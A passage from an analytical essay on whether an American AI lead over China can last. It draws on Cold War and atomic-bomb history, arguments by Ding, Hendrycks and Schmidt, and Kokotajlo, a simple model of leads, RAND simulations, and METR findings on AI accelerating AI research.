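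Chinese researchers also have easier contact with foreigners than Soviet researchers did. They read the same papers as Americans, many have studied or worked in the United States, and their companies publish models that Americans use. The Chinese government has begun to limit this contact, advising leading AI researchers in early 2025 not to travel to the United States, according to The Wall Street Journal. Further restrictions could do the same damage as Soviet travel restrictions did.

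The United States also has more to lose from an embargo on China than it did from CoCom. Trade with the Soviet bloc was small, while China has been one of Nvidia's largest markets and refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that the chip and defence industries need. When China tightened its own export controls on rare earths in 2025, Washington had to bargain. This helps explain why the administration sold access to the H200 while prosecuting people for smuggling it.

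Because of these differences, an extra thousand chips would do more for Moonshot or DeepSeek than an extra Western computer did for most Soviet institutions, so withholding chips sets China back more. The differences also make controls on knowledge less effective, since Chinese engineers can work out within months most of what American companies hide. The chip controls will lose much of their force if Chinese factories get reliable EUV machines, which, according to Reuters, will not happen before 2028.

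## Arguments from these cases about how long an AI lead can last

Chinese companies now match American AI models after roughly four to eight months. Writers who start from the same historical cases disagree about whether a lead of that size will last and whether it matters much while it does. Some expect AI leads to erode as earlier ones did. Others argue that a lead of months could be enough for dominance if progress becomes very fast, or that AI could break the historical pattern by helping its owner build better AI.

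### Why leads might erode

Jeffrey Ding, who studied earlier industrial revolutions as a researcher at Stanford University, thinks governments worry too much about being first. In the Stanford HAI interview *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), he argues that a country gains more by spreading a new technology throughout its economy than by inventing it. In the late eighteenth century, Britain developed the puddling process, which made wrought iron cheap, but iron goods never became a large share of British exports or earned monopoly profits. The process affected growth only from about 1815, after cheap iron had led to precision machining and the wide use of iron machinery.

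Ding's other example is the machine tool industry between 1870 and 1914. Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science than the United States and built very sophisticated tools, but the Americans used such tools in far more industries, to make goods from interchangeable parts. Ding attributes this to the supply of engineers. Within a few decades the number of American universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than 100, and many of them trained mechanics. Britain trained too few engineers, while Germany trained many but taught them theory that had little to do with factories.

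Ding says that if AI spreads in the same way, its effect on national productivity might not show until four decades after the breakthroughs of the 2010s. On this view, keeping a rival a few months behind in research matters little.

The Soviet experience with computers and copiers supports Ding, since Soviet institutions wasted much of what they obtained. But four decades is probably too long. He gave the interview in January 2022, before ChatGPT, and Fink and colleagues found that new technologies now reach countries much faster than they used to. His argument also concerns economic growth, whereas a country that used AI to break a rival's codes would benefit without spreading it through thousands of firms.

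In *A Cold War Model for AI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, expect rivals to end an AI lead by force if they can't catch up. They begin with the American atomic monopoly, which they say lasted only four years before the Soviet Union achieved parity. The Soviet Union had only built its first copy of the bomb by then, but their main argument does not depend on this. They think a country about to build AI vastly smarter than people would look so dangerous that its rivals might threaten to sabotage it, for example with cyberattacks on its data centres. They expect the United States to make such threats if China were ahead, and China or Russia to make them if the United States were.

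During the Second World War, Germany captured the world's main heavy water plant, in Norway, and used its output for nuclear research. Ord recounts that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the plant because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. In the peacetime cases, the stronger side planned or carried out the sabotage. The Americans and British planned to spike Soviet calcium with boron while they held the monopoly, and Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges of a much weaker state. The Soviet Union responded to the American monopoly by building its own bomb and did not sabotage the American plants. Cyberattacks are cheaper and easier to deny than raids, so a weaker state might now be more willing to sabotage a leader, but none of these cases is an example of that.

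### When a lead of months might be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the future of AI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could come to dominate even if AI progress is gradual. Many people expected AI to transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many competing projects and a good deal of trade and theft between them. They concluded that nobody would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to take over the world. Kokotajlo accepted their picture of the future but put the chance of such an advantage at 30 percent or more.

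He began by considering how much a 30-year lead would have mattered in the past. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could beat any number of planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He thought that Germany in 1939 would probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. If progress runs 10 times faster, a three-year lead should matter as much as a 30-year lead did then, and if it runs 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

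He argued that a project could build such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Everyone can use published ideas, but the leader can also use the ones it keeps secret, so it stays ahead of each rival. He also argued that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. A leading company would not have to sell its ideas to survive either; DeepMind, for example, had run at a loss for years on its parent company's money. He thought Britain had failed to hoard its machinery because a whole economy leaks far more than one company does.

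Kokotajlo also considered whether rivals might pool their research against the leader. He argued that this would be harder than sharing goods, because AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face, and that a coalition that managed it would in effect be another single project.

The comparison with Britain is only partly convincing, since the Manhattan Project was a single, closely guarded organisation and still lost its bomb design to Soviet spies. The Soviets spent most of the next four years building plants, so the delay is weak evidence that secrets can be kept. Rivals can also reproduce an AI company's ideas without a leak. OpenAI's rivals reproduced its first reasoning model in less than five months, largely by working out the method themselves.

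One of his figures is also too high. He imagined a lead shrinking from a year to six months, and equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. By his own multipliers they would equal 5 to 50 years, and the lower figure is well short of the 30 years he needed.

A few months later he withdrew the argument because of a more basic mistake. He had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas the leader is hoarding and the time a rival needs to catch up. He compared the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they speed up, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, as published research helps both projects, the gap in seconds shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead while everyone speeds up tenfold is therefore almost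 as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive, and that leads of that size were fairly common.

### A small model of a lead

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to locate. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, and its numbers are not measurements. It uses four quantities:

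- *L* is the lead in years.
- *s* is the share of all new ideas that the leader finds and keeps private.
- *λ* is the leak rate, the fraction of the leader's private ideas that rivals steal or rediscover each year.
- *g* is the yearly growth in the pace of progress.

Suppose the whole field produces *P* new ideas a year and the leader holds *H* private ones. Each year the leader adds *sP* ideas to its private stock and loses *λH* of them. A follower that learns *P* ideas a year needs *H/P* years to catch up, so *L = H/P*. Since *P* grows at the rate *g*, a fixed stock of private ideas is worth less time each year. The lead therefore changes at the rate

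*dL/dt = s − (λ + g)L*

and settles where gains and losses balance, at *L = s/(λ + g)*.

If the leader keeps a tenth of new ideas private and loses a fifth of its private stock each year, its lead settles at half a year when the pace of new ideas is constant. If that pace grows by 30 percent a year, the lead settles at about ten weeks, although the leader guards its secrets just as well. At that growth rate, even a three-year lead would fall to about five months within five years.

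Ord thinks the leak rate would be much higher than a fifth a year. He guesses that even if an AI project had security as tight as Los Alamos's, its key ideas would get out between two months and two years after each breakthrough. If we treat that range as the average delay, the leak rate would be 0.5 to 6 a year.

| Private share (*s*) | Leak rate (*λ*) | Growth in pace (*g*) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
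| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.4 months |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.5 months |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.3 | 1 month |

Researchers measure a gap of four to eight months today. With the pace growing by 30 percent a year, the leader would have to keep between a quarter and a half of all new ideas private to produce that gap, even at Ord's slowest leak rate. American companies may do that, but it is more likely that part of their lead comes from having more chips, which the model leaves out and which don't leak as ideas do.

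The model also shows that Kokotajlo may have conceded too much. If the pace grows continuously by 30 percent a year, it is 4.5 times as fast after five years. The leader's ten weeks then contain as much progress as 11 months did at the start, so the lead in progress is bigger than the original six months. Which measure matters depends on what the lead is for. A country that wants better weapons than its rival cares about the lead in progress, and Kokotajlo accepted that military advantage might depend on ideas more than on time. Ord cares about time, because he wants the leader to be able to pause and make its AI safe before a rival overtakes it. He concludes that safety work cannot wait until the end, since rivals would be so close behind that almost no time would be left.

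In the model so far, private ideas do not help the leader find new ones. If they do, at a rate *a*, the lead changes at the rate *s + (a − λ − g)L*. With *λ* at 0.2 and *g* at 0.3, the lead settles at one year when *a* is 0.4 and at two years when *a* is 0.45. If *a* exceeds *λ + g*, here 0.5, the lead never stops growing, though it may grow slowly. With *a* at 0.6, a lead of ten weeks takes about ten years to grow to two and a quarter years.

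People who expect leads to erode in effect assume a high *λ*. Kokotajlo originally assumed a low *λ*, but he withdrew his argument because of *g*. A lead compounds only if *a* is high.

### Simulations of compounding leads

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma of RAND, is the most detailed attempt to work out when a lead would compound. It simulates a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc, that can differ in the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and how many chips and data centres they have. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation, saturated markets and hardware shortages work against the leader. The simulation assumes that AI can reliably do any work a person can.

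Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing most of the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then faded. He counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that ratio. At that point, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output.

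| Head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The follower caught up in about a fifth of all runs. In the rest, the gap was widening but had not reached 100-fold by year 20, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. Making the head start eight times longer raised the share of runaway runs only from about 42 to 60 percent, a smaller effect than one might expect. If that is right, controls that stretch a lead by a few months would have little effect on who dominates.

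In 96 percent of the runaway runs, better AI directly sped up AI progress. The median time to a 100-fold gap in these runs was about ten years, and the fastest took three, according to Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The other 82 runaway runs had a median of about 14.5 years. In 80 of them, the leader reached that gap by reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two relied on experience gained from wide use, because that route usually ran into a chip shortage.

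These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for the self-reinforcing effect of better AI. He drew values evenly between −0.30, where gaps close by themselves, and 0.50, where they widen by themselves, so the effect was positive in roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. About four in five of those runs ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others. The headline result of 40 to 60 percent therefore mostly reflects how often he assumed self-reinforcement.

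Sytsma calculated the upper limit of 0.50 from estimates of how much automated research might speed up software progress. He took a fourfold speedup and assumed that half of software progress matters for the overall quality of AI, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the gain after leaks and imitation. The cases of Britain, the bomb and Soviet computing are largely about that last fraction, which he set at a quarter for simplicity. If the leader kept a tenth, the upper limit would be about 0.21, and the effect would be positive in about two runs in five.

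The model also keeps the follower's rate of catching up constant however far behind it falls. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, many of the gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead be very large but limited. The Soviet Union did speed up its efforts in this way after Hiroshima. Sytsma leaves out alliances and trade, and presents the results as a guide to which forces matter, not as a forecast.

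Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The stronger of his two policies combined limits on the leader's chips and infrastructure with measures to slow its research. At full strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the runs driven by hardware or wide use, but in only 12 percent of those driven by self-improving AI. Acting earlier raised that 12 percent to about 25 percent. Resource denial has usually been used by leaders, such as Britain and the United States, against followers. A follower can use it against a leader only if it controls something the leader needs, as China does with rare earths.

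### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

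Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make the estimate hard for outsiders to check. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to read it. The redactions do confirm one part of Kokotajlo's argument, since a leading company now believes it has ideas worth keeping secret.

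However, METR's figure does not measure *a*. If every company sped up as much as Anthropic, *g* would rise and the leader's advantage in time would shrink. Only a speed-up that rivals do not share can make a lead compound. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, which might mean that Anthropic is pulling away. METR offered two less dramatic explanations, that Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated and that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

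If the whole field's pace rose by 40 percent in a year, *g* would be about 0.34. Even at Ord's slowest leak rate, *a* would have to exceed 0.84, so a company with 100 private ideas would have to get more than 84 new ones each year from those ideas alone. A company can raise *a* by keeping its best models for its own researchers, but once it sells a model, its rivals can use that model for their research too.

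An earlier speed-up did spread to other developers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress, apparently because of reasoning models. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model within months of the first.

The outlook for the next year is disputed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in research, but that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same findings. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that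 bottlenecks could appear.

Even AI companies find it hard to judge how much of their research AI is doing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

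Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic, saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's part in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported. The two companies may measure different things, or the effect may be recent enough that a month or two makes a difference. If AI is speeding up progress at one company but not at another, it could widen the gap between them.

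### How far the atomic comparison carries

Ord's guess about leaks relies on one very successful case of spying. He acknowledges that only the Soviet Union did so well, perhaps because it had invested heavily in spy networks and could recruit from communist societies abroad. He still expects spying to work well for anyone who tries it seriously, and thinks a belief in open research might now motivate leakers as communism once did.

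His history also shows that rivals can overlook published ideas. American physicists published their discovery of neptunium in 1940, but the Soviets noticed the article only three years later, after their spies had told them about plutonium. How fast a secret leaks depends partly on how closely rivals are watching, and AI companies watch one another closely.

Espionage also matters less if progress depends mainly on scale. Some researchers believe that existing methods will produce far more powerful AI if developers simply train larger models on more chips. If so, a stolen idea is of little use to a company without the chips, much as a bomb design was to a country without plutonium. If progress depends instead on a few insights, one good spy could close much of the gap. Researchers' judgment about which experiments to run is harder to steal because it is tacit knowledge.

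This argument applies to stolen ideas but not to stolen models. A country that stole a bomb design still had to build the reactors, whereas the weights of a finished AI model already contain the results of the training run. A rival that copied the weights would benefit from the leader's chips without owning them, although it would still need chips to run the model and to train the next one. The more progress depends on scale, the more valuable the weights are to steal.

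Ord warns against reading the atomic history as a forecast. He calls it "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", and notes that chance mattered so much that the same projects might turn out differently if history were rerun. His dates for later weapons suggest that a single figure for a lead would be unreliable. The Soviet Union trailed the United States by four years with the fission bomb, by one or three with the fusion bomb, and by one with the intercontinental missile. France tested a fission bomb four years before China, but China had a fusion bomb one year before France and an intercontinental missile 14 years before France.

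Leads in one weapon did not grow into larger leads in the next, which is evidence against the idea that leads compound. But a fission bomb does not help anyone do physics, so this is weak evidence about AI. Computers are a closer comparison because engineers use them to design better computers. The American lead over the Soviet Union in computers did widen for two decades, though weaknesses peculiar to the Soviet economy explain much of that.
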